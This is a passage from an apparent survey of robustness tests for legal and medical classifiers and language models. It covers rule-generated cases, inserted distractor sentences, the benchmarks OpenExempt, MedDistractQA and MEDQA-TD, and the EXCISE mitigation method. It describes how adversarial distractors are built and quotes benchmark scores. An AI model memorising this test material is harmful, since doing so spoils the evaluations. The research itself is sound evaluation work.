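The networks in the first row had learned almost nothing about distance. They had probably learned some of the other conditions badly too, because a network that ignored only age and distance would have scored about 83% on the single-failure test. Twenty times as much training data of the same kind helped only a little. Changing the mix of cases helped far more. Training on 2,400 single-failure cases produced better results on both dedicated tests than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. But a developer who compared the two networks trained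 on 2,400 cases by ordinary accuracy would choose the worse one, which scored 99.0% against the other's 96.1%.

Even a network that has learned a condition may put the boundary in the wrong place. After training on single-failure cases, Bench-Capon's networks scored about 98% on similar cases, yet they accepted women from about age 45 and men from about age 50. In Steging and colleagues' experiments, networks placed the boundaries at the correct ages only after training on 50,000 such cases.

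The networks were able to learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to those two conditions and removed the irrelevant values, the networks scored 98% or more on nearly every test. In the full version, the networks could classify almost all the ordinary training cases correctly without learning either condition, because cases that failed one of them almost always failed other conditions too.

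### The same test on a real statute

Steging and colleagues also encoded two articles of the Dutch civil code that determine when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. The rule uses ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair arises in 112 of them. After training on 500 cases that covered about a third of the possibilities, the networks scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test.

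One test varied only the facts that decide imputability, meaning whether the act can be attributed to the person. The networks scored 91% to 94%, not much better than the 87.5% that a classifier would score by always finding a duty. They were right whenever the act was imputable. When it was not, their average output was 0.875 on a scale where 0 was correct. Steging and colleagues interpret this as a wrong decision in 87.5% of those cases, but an average output is not a count of wrong decisions. The accuracy figures imply a somewhat lower share, between about half and three quarters. Either way, the networks largely ignored a condition that the statute requires.

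### What carries over to text

All of these networks were given the facts directly, so they never had to work out from a sentence that someone is 62, or that a person who "left for Spain in March" is absent from the UK. The experiments therefore cannot show whether misleading wording would affect a classifier. The 52 irrelevant values were also weak distractors, because a random number does not suggest either label. Steging and colleagues report that these values did not seem to affect the networks' performance.

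The problem with ordinary test sets carries over to text classifiers, because it depends only on how often conditions fail together. If most rejected asylum claims in a collection fail on several grounds, a classifier could ignore one of those grounds and lose very little accuracy. Testers can also use the same remedy, which is to find or write near misses, cases that meet every condition except one.

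### Bankruptcy cases written as text

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates cases in English about American bankruptcy law, which has exemptions that let people who file for bankruptcy (debtors) keep some of their property. Each exemption protects a category of property, often up to a dollar limit. Federal and state exemptions differ, and where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing determines which state's exemptions apply.

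To generate a case, a program first samples the facts, such as the debtor's marital status, homes and possessions. The possessions come from a collection of more than 500 items. Experts have labelled each item with every exemption that could protect it in each jurisdiction. The program then turns the facts into prose using templates. Language models proposed wordings for these templates, and a legal professional screened them for ambiguity. Finally, the program calculates the answer from a structured version of the statutes.

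The model receives the facts and the statutes and performs one of five tasks. Two resemble text classification, though several labels can be correct at once. In one, the model decides which jurisdictions' exemptions the debtor may use, and in the other, it matches each possession to the exemptions that could protect it. The other three tasks require dollar amounts. In the hardest task, the model must find the plan that protects the most property overall when several possessions may have to share the same limit.

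One of the two types of distractor is an irrelevant fact, such as property the debtor does not own or travel that does not change where the debtor lives. In one example case, Megha and Dalia Joshi own a Bluetooth speaker, a calico cat, a tapestry and a pistol. The text also mentions a savings account of $8,150 in the debtor's name, with tax forms sent to the debtor's address, but the money was an irrevocable gift to a 14-year-old nephew. The correct answer includes the four possessions but not the account.

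In the same case, Megha spent 28 days in Arizona on a boating course and rented a boat slip there. This is a weaker distractor because the trip ended in 2021 and the 730 days began in March 2022. A model that mistook the trip for a move would still arrive at the right state.

Opinion statements are subjective remarks about property or eligibility that have no legal force. One might say that the debtor's brother thinks the pistol cannot be protected. Servantez and colleagues test irrelevant facts, opinions, and both together, and compare each with a baseline that has the same settings but neither kind of statement. Every set has 100 test cases per task.

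The table gives F1 scores for two tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Matching: baseline | Matching: irrelevant facts | Matching: opinions | Best plan: baseline | Best plan: irrelevant facts | Best plan: opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 52.9 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 14.8 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
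| o4-mini | 72.5 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 73.4 | 40.0 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 48.6 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 81.7 | 50.7 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 14.3 | 60.1 | 46.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.1 | 40.8 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 13.1 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 81.7 | 62.1 | 71.8 |
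| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.8 | 45.3 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.4 | 45.9 | 31.4 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 |

On the matching task, which is closer to classification, irrelevant facts had little effect on scores. No model lost more than nine points, and several scored slightly higher. Opinions lowered some models' scores more. DeepSeek-V3 lost 26 points, DeepSeek-R1 22 and o4-mini 20, while GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models improved or barely changed.

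Each type of statement lowered every model's score on the planning task, and irrelevant facts did more harm than the other type for all models except GPT-4.1. o3's score fell from 87.6 to 14.8, although it had handled irrelevant facts well when matching exemptions. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant statements in simple tasks but have trouble with the same statements in complex ones.

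The scoring may explain part of this contrast. The matching task averages the scores for individual possessions, whereas a single mistake can spoil a whole plan. For example, a model that protects the nephew's savings may use up a limit needed for the debtor's own property. A small tendency to be distracted could therefore lower the matching score slightly and the planning score a lot.

None of the sets adds neutral filler, so some of the loss may come from the added length. The published comparison uses average scores, which do not show how many individual answers changed. With 100 cases per set, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored six points higher on planning with both types of statement than with irrelevant facts alone. A loss of 73 points is too large to attribute to chance, but the small gains on the matching task are not good evidence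 that distractors help. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are for an older generation.

### Criminal charges before and after an edit

OpenExempt mainly tests whether models ignore what they should. In *Which Changes Matter?* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues also test whether predictions change when they should, as in a directional test. They generated 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law from templates for crimes such as bribery, drug dealing and traffic accidents. Each pair contains an original case and an edited version, both labeled with the statutes that apply to each suspect. The edits change facts such as the amount of money, the harm caused, or whether the suspect acted intentionally.

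This design allows a stricter score than most directional tests because each edited case τ(*x*) has its own gold label *y*_τ, separate from that of the original case *x*. The classifier *f* should satisfy *f*(τ(*x*)) = *y*_τ, so a prediction that changes to the wrong statute counts as an error.

When the edit should have changed the label, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right set of statutes in 69.1% of cases. Asking it to reason through the elements of each crime raised this to 70.8%, and giving it worked examples raised it to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues' system, LexGuard, reached 77.0%. It extracts facts and proposes statutes with GPT-5.2, then uses a logic solver to check whether the facts satisfy each statute's conditions.

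Some pairs combine several edits, so these scores measure a model's handling of individual conditions less well than the design intended. One printed example adds three facts to a bribery case: there was an intermediary, someone benefited, and the suspect surrendered. The recorded label change is that Article 67, which covers surrender, now applies. A model could pass by noticing the surrender and ignoring the other two changes.

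Combined edits also make it harder to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. In the published breakdown for LexGuard, 55% of the cases in the "noise" category had a changed label, presumably because they also contained a material edit. The breakdown lists 296 instances, far fewer than 8,000, and its scores exclude cases where the system returned no answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested easily confused statutes, such as those on theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. The model had to select which statutes in a group of similar ones applied, if any. When at least one applied, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right ones 58.6% of the time, compared with 88.7% for LexGuard. GPT-5.2 mostly erred by leaving out an applicable statute, which it did in 39.4% of cases, while it selected a wrong one from the group in 6.4%. Adding worked examples reduced the omissions to 35.3% but raised the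 wrong selections to 7.5%, so the examples may simply have made the model more likely to select any statute.

LexGuard's remaining errors clustered in particular areas of law. It left out an applicable statute in all four smuggling cases and all four safety-accident cases, but with so few cases per group, these results are only tentative evidence of where it is weak.

### Editing one condition at a time

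Changing a condition does not always change the decision. Suppose an applicant needs both residency and a job to be approved. Losing residency turns an approval into a rejection if the applicant is employed, but an unemployed applicant is rejected either way. A tester who edits the residency and sees no change in the output therefore cannot tell whether this is an error without knowing whether the applicant has a job.

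Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, measured how often this happens in cases adapted from two existing collections, one of contracts and one of questions about eligibility rules. They labelled each condition as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, then used a fixed rule to combine the labels into a decision. When all the conditions must hold, the decision is "yes" if all are satisfied and "no" if any one fails. When one condition is enough, the decision is "yes" if any one is satisfied and "no" if all fail. Under both rules, any other combination gives "insufficient evidence".

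A language model, GPT-5.4, rewrote one piece of evidence at a time and left the rule and the other evidence unchanged. It reversed, weakened, or strengthened the evidence, or replaced it with a different fact or irrelevant content. A program also deleted the evidence in some versions. As controls, Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases and inserted distractors, which should not change the decision. The full set has 6,913 pairs, including 1,916 controls.

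In the test portion, 978 pairs had an edit to the evidence itself:

| Effect of the edit | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The condition stayed the same | 495 |
| The condition changed but the decision did not | 256 |
| Both the condition and the decision changed | 227 |

Of the 483 edits that changed a condition, 53% left the decision unchanged. That share depends on how the researchers built the pairs and may differ in real cases, but it shows why a directional test has to account for the state of every other condition. The single-failure cases in the benefit experiment avoid this problem because all the other conditions hold, so the decision always depends on the one being tested.

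Zhang and colleagues used these pairs to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to recognise which evidence could change a decision. The training was only partly successful. When given a single unedited case, the model correctly classified a piece of evidence as critical or not critical 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% before training. Always answering "not critical" would have been correct 58.9% of the time.

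Given both versions of a case, the trained system correctly predicted the new decision for 91.4% of the edits to evidence, three percentage points more than the best competing method. But for paraphrases and inserted distractors, it wrongly predicted a changed decision 6.3 percentage points more often than that method. Training a model to change its prediction after important edits may therefore make it more likely to do so after unimportant ones.

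### Checking the generated labels

A rule guarantees the gold label only if its input conditions are correct. In the benefit experiment they must be correct, because the program sets the person's age directly. With text, someone has to judge whether a rewritten sentence still shows that the condition holds. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to help with those judgements.

Three reviewers then independently judged each pair in a random sample of 400 and discussed their disagreements afterwards. They could see the rule, both versions of the case and the original labels, but not the labels assigned after the edit.

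| What the reviewers checked | Correct pairs out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The evidence belonged to the stated condition | 400 (100%) |
| The edit did what it was meant to do | 389 (97.3%) |
| The label for the edited condition was right | 363 (90.8%) |
| The resulting decision was right | 385 (96.3%) |

The condition was wrong in 37 pairs, but the decision was wrong in only 15 because some wrong conditions did not change the outcome. A 9% error rate for conditions matters when a study compares models that differ by two or three points. Before running their experiments, Zhang and colleagues corrected the errors they found. The audit did not check the original labels, so any mistakes in them would have gone undetected.

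These edits were far more reliable than the riskier medical edits that Moradi and colleagues had readers review. But the tasks differ, and Zhang and colleagues had already discarded edits that failed their checks.

### Tidy cases and open-textured terms

Lawyers may object that generated cases are much tidier than real ones. The criminal cases written by Chen and colleagues average 135 Chinese characters, while the real judgments in one of their other datasets average 889. OpenExempt removes references to outside statutes and describes each possession in enough detail to determine which exemptions apply. In a real case, the client may not know who owns a savings account, and the file may contain contradictory statements about it.

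A more serious objection is that the generated tests omit much of what lawyers argue about, because they avoid open-textured terms, whose application to new cases no definition can settle in advance. In 1993 Bench-Capon asked whether neural networks could handle such terms, but every condition in his rule has a sharp boundary. Servantez and colleagues deliberately leave out exemptions that depend on whether property is "reasonably necessary", because they want objectively correct answers, and they present their tests as a complement to other evaluations. Chen and colleagues leave open-textured norms to future work.

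Only generated cases come with a known reason for the right answer. In a real judgment, the outcome may be known while people still dispute which facts decided it. In a generated case, the tester knows that the nephew's account is irrelevant and that the distance of 60 miles is decisive. If a model's answer depends on the account, nobody can defend it as a reasonable reading of the law.

Failures on generated cases are therefore more informative than successes. If a model includes the nephew's savings when the text plainly states whose money it is, there is little reason to trust it with a longer and messier file. A model that leaves them out may still be misled when ownership is unclear, and the result doesn't show how it would interpret "reasonably necessary".

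Test cases generated from a rule can show that a classifier ignores a condition, but estimating how many people would receive the wrong decision as a result requires records of real applications. The network that ignored distance would make few mistakes if nearly all real applicants who failed the distance condition also failed others, but many if most refused applicants failed only one condition. Steging and colleagues consider the second pattern typical of benefit claims.

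## Distracting sentences inserted into clinical cases

Few medical questions have an answer that a program can calculate from a written rule, so researchers have often taken their gold labels from licensing exams. An exam question describes a patient and lists several answers, one of which the examiners accept. The tester adds a distracting, medical-sounding sentence to the description and checks whether the model still picks the accepted answer.

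Suppose a man wakes with a hot, swollen big toe after a heavy meal. The accepted diagnosis is gout, and one of the wrong options is a stress fracture. Two main types of distractor could suggest the wrong option:

- **A clinical word used non-clinically:** "He joked that his household budget has a stress fracture."
- **Another person's illness:** "His neighbour mentioned that her daughter had a stress fracture last spring."

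### MedDistractQA

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, MedDistractQA, in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They started with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. For each question, they took a clinical term from a wrong option and had GPT-4o (2024) write a short sentence that used the term in a clinically irrelevant way. In the Nonliteral version, the term appears in a joke or figure of speech. In the Bystander version, it applies to someone other than the patient, sometimes a pet. Their examples include a patient whose zodiac sign is Cancer and an aunt whose fish had a heart attack.

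They ran 29 models on the original and altered questions. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | Nonliteral | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (8) | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Open, general (18) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, fine-tuned on medical text (3) | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Losses for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both from 2025, were among the most robust. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less, and original scores accounted for about half of the variation in losses between models.

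Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall to how much accuracy models lost, though a comparison with only three medical models could easily miss a moderate effect. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical (both 2024), started from the same general model, Llama-3-8B (2024). Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than Llama-3-8B. UltraMedical seemed to lose more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect either.

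Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which software finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. They used the best-matching paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9, depending on the model. But they added the paragraphs to the original questions, not to the ones with distractors. The result therefore shows that retrieved text can itself distract a model, but not whether retrieval would recover the accuracy lost to distractors such as a joke or a mention of a relative's illness.

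### Distractors aimed at one wrong answer

In October 2026, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, introduced a harder test set, MEDQA-TD, in which every distractor has a particular wrong option as its target. They built it in three steps, all using the open model GPT-OSS-120B (2025):

1. The model wrote eight candidate sentences of each type for each wrong option.
2. The same model judged which options each candidate suggested. The researchers discarded any that suggested the accepted answer or missed the intended one.
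3. The model answered the question with each remaining candidate added, and the researchers kept the most damaging one.

To measure the damage, let *g* be the accepted answer, *o* any wrong option, and *p*ₒ(*c*) the log-probability that the model assigns to option *o* when candidate *c* is present. The researchers looked for the candidate and wrong option with the largest value of:

*p*ₒ(*c*) − *p*_g(*c*)

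Jia and Liang's worst-case procedure also kept the most damaging sentence, but it chose a new one for each system. In MEDQA-TD, one model's responses determined the distractors for all the others, so the set tests whether the same sentences mislead those models too.

The test set has 1,273 questions, each with one distractor of each of the two types. Each distractor comes at the end of the case, just before the question. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two types.

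| Model | Released | Original questions | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 2024 | 58.4 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 2024 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 2025 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before answering | 2025 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
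| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 2024 | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 2025 | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |

Each type of distractor lowered every model's score by between 19 and 32 points. The weakest scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's score on the original questions by 14 points, but the distractors still lowered its score by about 20 points.

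Most of the wrong answers were the options that the distractors pointed to. Qwen3-8B chose the option targeted by the Bystander sentence in 17.7% of questions before the sentence was added and in 59.5% after. The nine models chose the target 2.4 to 3.6 times as often with the distractor as without it.

Neither study includes neutral filler, but Hong and colleagues ran a control that serves a similar purpose. They added sentences of the same two types, written to suggest the accepted answer instead of a wrong one. Four models averaged about 65% on the original questions, 40.8% when the added sentence suggested a wrong option and 78.5% when it suggested the right one. Extra length cannot explain changes in both directions. However, all nine models did worst when the distractor was at the end of the case, scoring 4 to 10 points lower than when it was in the middle or at the beginning.

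### Checking the inserted sentences

Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology at a medical school, who had not helped build the test, independently reviewed 100 of the altered questions, 50 of each type. Neither thought that any inserted sentence changed the correct answer. When asked whether a clinician would use the inserted sentence as evidence, one student answered "possibly" for one question and the other did so for four. Neither answered "yes" for any question.

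This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that most of the distractors leave the correct answer unchanged. The reviewers found no faulty items in a random sample of 100, but up to about 4% of the full set could still be faulty, which would explain only a small part of the losses. The reviewers also knew which sentence had been inserted, and answered direct questions about it instead of solving both versions blind. Neither study reports how doctors score on the altered questions. Jia and Liang's human readers lost about three points to a randomly chosen distractor, and the same measurement for doctors would help to distinguish weak models from difficult questions.

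### Distractors work best on undecided models

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, Hong and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly without a distractor. They sorted these by the margin between the model's score for the accepted answer and its score for the option the distractor would target. Adding the distractor flipped 57% to 78% of answers to the target in the quarter with the smallest margins, and 10% to 25% in the quarter with the largest.

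A distractor that adds the same amount to the target's score on every question would produce this pattern, because it can only change the answer when the two options' scores are already close. This may also explain part of the link between accuracy and robustness in MedDistractQA. A model with better medical knowledge could have larger margins between the correct option and the others, so fewer of its correct answers would change even if the irrelevant sentence moved its scores just as much.

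Choosing the most damaging sentences also made the test harder. Two selection steps, picking the most vulnerable wrong option and then the most effective wording, each lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with random choices. A randomly chosen distracting sentence would still have lowered either model's accuracy by at least seven points. The losses on MEDQA-TD therefore measure how badly a model can fail, but they are a poor estimate of how often ordinary irrelevant remarks would mislead it.

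### Locating and blocking the suspect sentence

Unlike a tester, a hospital using the model does not know which sentence is the distractor. EXCISE is a method for finding that sentence and removing its influence while the model is running.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier words to later ones. Blocking all attention to a sentence makes a model process the rest of the text almost as if the sentence were absent. When Hong and colleagues blocked attention to known distractors, four models' average accuracy returned to about 64%, close to its original level.

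They compared this with switching off a fixed set of attention heads, network components that earlier research had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy on MEDQA-TD from 40.8% to 58.8%, but cut it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the added sentence suggested the right answer. The altered models were avoiding whatever the sentence suggested, which a test with only misleading sentences would not have shown.

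EXCISE first measures how much each sentence supports the model's current answer. Let *m* be the margin between the scores of the model's top two options. The software blocks sentence *i*, runs the model again and calculates the new margin *m*ᵢ between the same two options. The influence of the sentence is:

*a*ᵢ = *m* − *m*ᵢ

Suppose the model's margin for a stress fracture over gout is 2.0. Blocking the neighbour's remark lowers the margin to −0.5, so gout is now ahead and the remark has an influence of 2.5. Blocking the sentence about the heavy meal raises the margin to 2.3, so that sentence has an influence of −0.3. The remark has the largest influence, so it is the suspected distractor.

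The most influential sentence in an ordinary case is often an important finding, and blocking it would be a mistake. A second step therefore checks whether the suspect fits the rest of the case. The software runs the model on the sentence alone and on the remaining sentences alone, and compares the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes to represent each text. It first removes a component that nearly all the texts share. If *c*ᵢ is the similarity that remains, and the other sentences in the case have similarities with mean *c̄* and standard deviation σ, the mismatch is:

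*d*ᵢ = −(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / σ

EXCISE blocks the suspect sentence only if its mismatch exceeds a threshold chosen on separate development questions. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the threshold was 1, so the sentence had to be more than one standard deviation less similar than the average of the other sentences.

| Model | Original questions | Original, with EXCISE | MEDQA-TD | MEDQA-TD, with EXCISE |
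|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 61.7% | 33.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 59.6% | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 61.5% | 37.7% | 59.2% |

Without the second step, accuracy on the original questions fell by 8 to 10 points. EXCISE also raised accuracy by 5.7 to 24.8 points on BiasMedQA. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) created this dataset in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* by modifying USMLE questions to imitate common biases in clinical judgement.

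Again, instructing the models to ignore irrelevant text made almost no difference. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning described a remark about an aunt's parrot as a red herring and then used it as a clue to the diagnosis. A model's statement that a sentence is irrelevant is therefore weak evidence that the sentence had no effect.

### Adding other irrelevant remarks

Real cases may contain several irrelevant remarks, so Hong and colleagues added one to three more sentences before the distractor. They took these sentences from other questions and chose ones that shared no content words with the answer options. The added sentences resembled distractors but did not target anything in the question.

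EXCISE often still found the original distractor, though less reliably with more extra remarks. Among questions that the model got right in their original form but wrong in the altered form, EXCISE blocked the distractor in 54% to 80% of cases with one extra remark and in 35% to 64% with three. A simpler version, which blocked whichever sentence fitted the case least, blocked the distractor in only 24% to 31% of cases with one extra remark and mostly blocked the remark instead. Measuring influence matters more when a case contains several sentences that don't belong.

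The extra remarks also made the distractor less harmful. Without EXCISE, accuracy was 3.6 to 6.9 points higher with three extra remarks than with none, and the models chose the target less often. Out-of-place text did little damage unless it pointed to one of the answers. When a case had one extra remark, blocking it changed the answer in 10% to 14% of questions, compared with 8% to 10% for blocking an ordinary sentence of the case and 31% to 42% for blocking the distractor.

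Using EXCISE on hospital notes would be difficult. It needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of proprietary models rarely give. A case with *n* sentences takes 3*n* + 1 runs of the model, or about 25 for an exam question and 301 for a note of 100 sentences. EXCISE also blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of the original questions, which had no distractor. Its mismatch check most often missed Bystander sentences, perhaps because a relative's medical history resembles the patient's own. Relatives' illnesses are also the distractors most likely to appear in a real note.

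### An earlier test on clinical trials

MedDistractQA contains only invariance tests, whereas an earlier competition also included directional ones. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes the competition, in which a system read part of a report on a breast cancer trial and had to decide whether a statement followed from it (entailment) or conflicted with it (contradiction). Experts wrote and labelled the original statements. The organisers then produced 5,000 edited versions of the 500 test statements, mostly with a language model and human correction. The examples below are edits to a statement that the treatment lasts 14 days.

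| Edit | Example | Meaning | Test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same claim in other words | Kept | 1,500 |
| Added definition | A definition of "lacks energy" | Kept | 1,500 |
| Number restated | The treatment lasts two weeks | Kept | 224 |
| Rewritten as a contradiction | The treatment lasts a year | Changed | 1,500 |
| Number changed | The treatment lasts three hours | Changed | 276 |

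The added definitions are the closest to the distractors in the exam tests. They are true but irrelevant, and almost double the length of the statement.

The organisers scored the edits with two measures. Let *y* be an original statement and *x* its edited version, and let the prediction *f* be 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction.

- **Faithfulness** is the average of |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)| over edits that change the correct label, counting only statements whose original version the system labelled correctly.
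- **Consistency** is the average of 1 − |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)| over edits that leave the correct label the same, whether or not the original prediction was right.

Faithfulness is thus the pass rate on a directional test, and consistency is 1 minus the flip rate on an invariance test. Jullien and colleagues report averages of 0.719 for faithfulness and 0.67 for consistency across 25 systems. However, the individual faithfulness scores they list average about 0.69. Excluding one system that scored 0.03 gives the published figure.

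The organisers calculated F1 on the 500 unedited statements only, so a system could score well by using clues that the edits removed. A selection of entries shows how far the measures diverged:

| Main model | Released | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2023 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 2021 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
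| SciFive | 2021 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| BART | 2019 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The systems based on GPT-4 and DeBERTa had almost the same F1, but the GPT-4 system responded correctly to far more of the changes in meaning. The gap between SciFive and Gemini Pro was even larger. According to its scores, the BART system changed its answer after 61% of the edits that should not matter and only 3% of those that should. This is hard to believe and may point to a fault in the entry or its scoring.

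High faithfulness is not sufficient either. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can raise its faithfulness by predicting "contradiction" whenever the wording changes. The team's competition model, SOLAR 10.7B (2023), showed signs of this. Its faithfulness fell from 0.90 without worked examples in the prompt to 0.83 with two, while its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.71. It was also much better at recognising contradictions than at accepting paraphrases.

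The published averages combine several kinds of edit, so they do not measure the harm from the irrelevant definitions separately. To remove the definitions, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues kept only the first sentence that contained the word "trial". This improved their results, although they acknowledge that it sometimes discarded necessary information. The rule depends closely on how the organisers built the test, so it would not help with a discharge summary. The competition's models are several years old, and their scores are not evidence about current models.

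### Do exam questions stand in for clinical notes?

Exam writers include few irrelevant details. If a question mentions that the patient keeps a parrot, the parrot probably matters, and candidates learn to look for its significance. A model trained on many such questions may reasonably treat every sentence as a clue. On this view, tests like MedDistractQA, which insert irrelevant sentences, penalize the model for following a convention of the exam.

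One of the answers printed in MedDistractQA fits this objection. The question concerned a boy with urinary symptoms, and the added sentence joked that a mystery novel had a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o repeatedly called the joke a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that the virus it took this to mean doesn't usually cause urinary infections. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it reads like an exam candidate's guess at what the examiner meant.

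Treating every sentence as a clue would be a fault in a hospital, though it may be sensible in an exam, because real notes contain far more irrelevant text. The original exam cases average about 100 words, while the Boston discharge notes that Mukherjee and colleagues used are typically about 15 times as long. Software that drafts notes from recorded consultations could add more irrelevant text, since patients and doctors also chat. If a model uses a sentence as a clue even when it is plainly about someone other than the patient, a developer has reason to check how the model handles real notes.

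That reply justifies testing on notes, but it isn't evidence that the exam results would carry over to them. A model might treat an exam question and a discharge summary differently, and the extra remarks in MEDQA-TD weakened the distractors. A single misleading sentence might have less influence in a long note, but a long note might also contain many of them.

Two studies used irrelevant text that was not designed to suggest a wrong answer. Safrai and Azaria (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*, added a sentence of small talk after every sentence of 122 USMLE questions. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 (2022) fell from 72.1% to 68.9% on multiple-choice questions, which could easily be chance, and from 61.5% to 44.3% when it answered without options. GPT-4 (2023) was unaffected in both formats. The drop without options suggests that irrelevant text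 can lower accuracy, at least for the older model, even when there are no listed answers to search for hints.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, used open-ended questions about lung cancer, partly because they consider multiple-choice exams a poor measure of clinical skill. On questions that asked for a treatment decision, redundant details lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) only from 0.62 to 0.60, while false premises lowered it to 0.33. There were only 17 such questions, and a false premise is misinformation, which a good doctor should correct, not just ignore. Still, the results of both studies fit the MEDQA-TD finding that stronger models cope fairly well with irrelevant text that suggests no particular answer.

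In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in practice. They excluded MedDistractQA from the 11 and classified it as "intentional misrepresentation", which they define as adversarial or deceptive intent that would not arise in real clinical interactions. That label seems fair for a joke about DNA written to match a wrong option. But they also applied it to Safrai and Azaria's small talk, although patients do make small talk, so their count may understate how many tests are relevant to practice.

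The Bystander results are more relevant to clinical classifiers than the results for jokes. Discharge summaries commonly mention relatives' illnesses, and some of these will be the condition that the classifier has to label, whereas jokes that happen to name a rival diagnosis must be rare. However, family history in real notes often has its own heading, which could help a model distinguish it from the patient's own history.

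The evidence also covers a limited range of models. MEDQA-TD's nine results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, none larger than 27 billion parameters. The proprietary models in MedDistractQA date from 2025 or earlier and lost only about four points on average, but its distractors were not selected for difficulty. We can't tell from these results whether the proprietary models would also lose little on MEDQA-TD's harder sentences, or whether newer systems would lose as much as the small open models did.

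## Legally irrelevant facts in simulated judgments

To test whether a language model relies on facts that the law treats as irrelevant, researchers have borrowed a method from experiments on human judges. They write several versions of one case, varying a fact that should matter and a fact that should not, and compare the model's decisions. Unlike an exam question, an appeal may have no single accepted answer, because competent judges can decide it differently. Researchers can instead compare the model with judges who have read the same versions, without assuming that those judges decided correctly.

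### How a factorial vignette works

A vignette is a case description written for an experiment. In a factorial design, the researcher combines every version of one factor with every version of another. Suppose a court must affirm or reverse a conviction. The researcher varies whether an earlier decision on the same legal question (a precedent) supports the conviction, and whether the defendant comes across as likeable. This gives four versions of the case, shown here with invented rates of affirming:

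| | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 90% | 70% |
| Precedent opposes the conviction | 50% | 30% |

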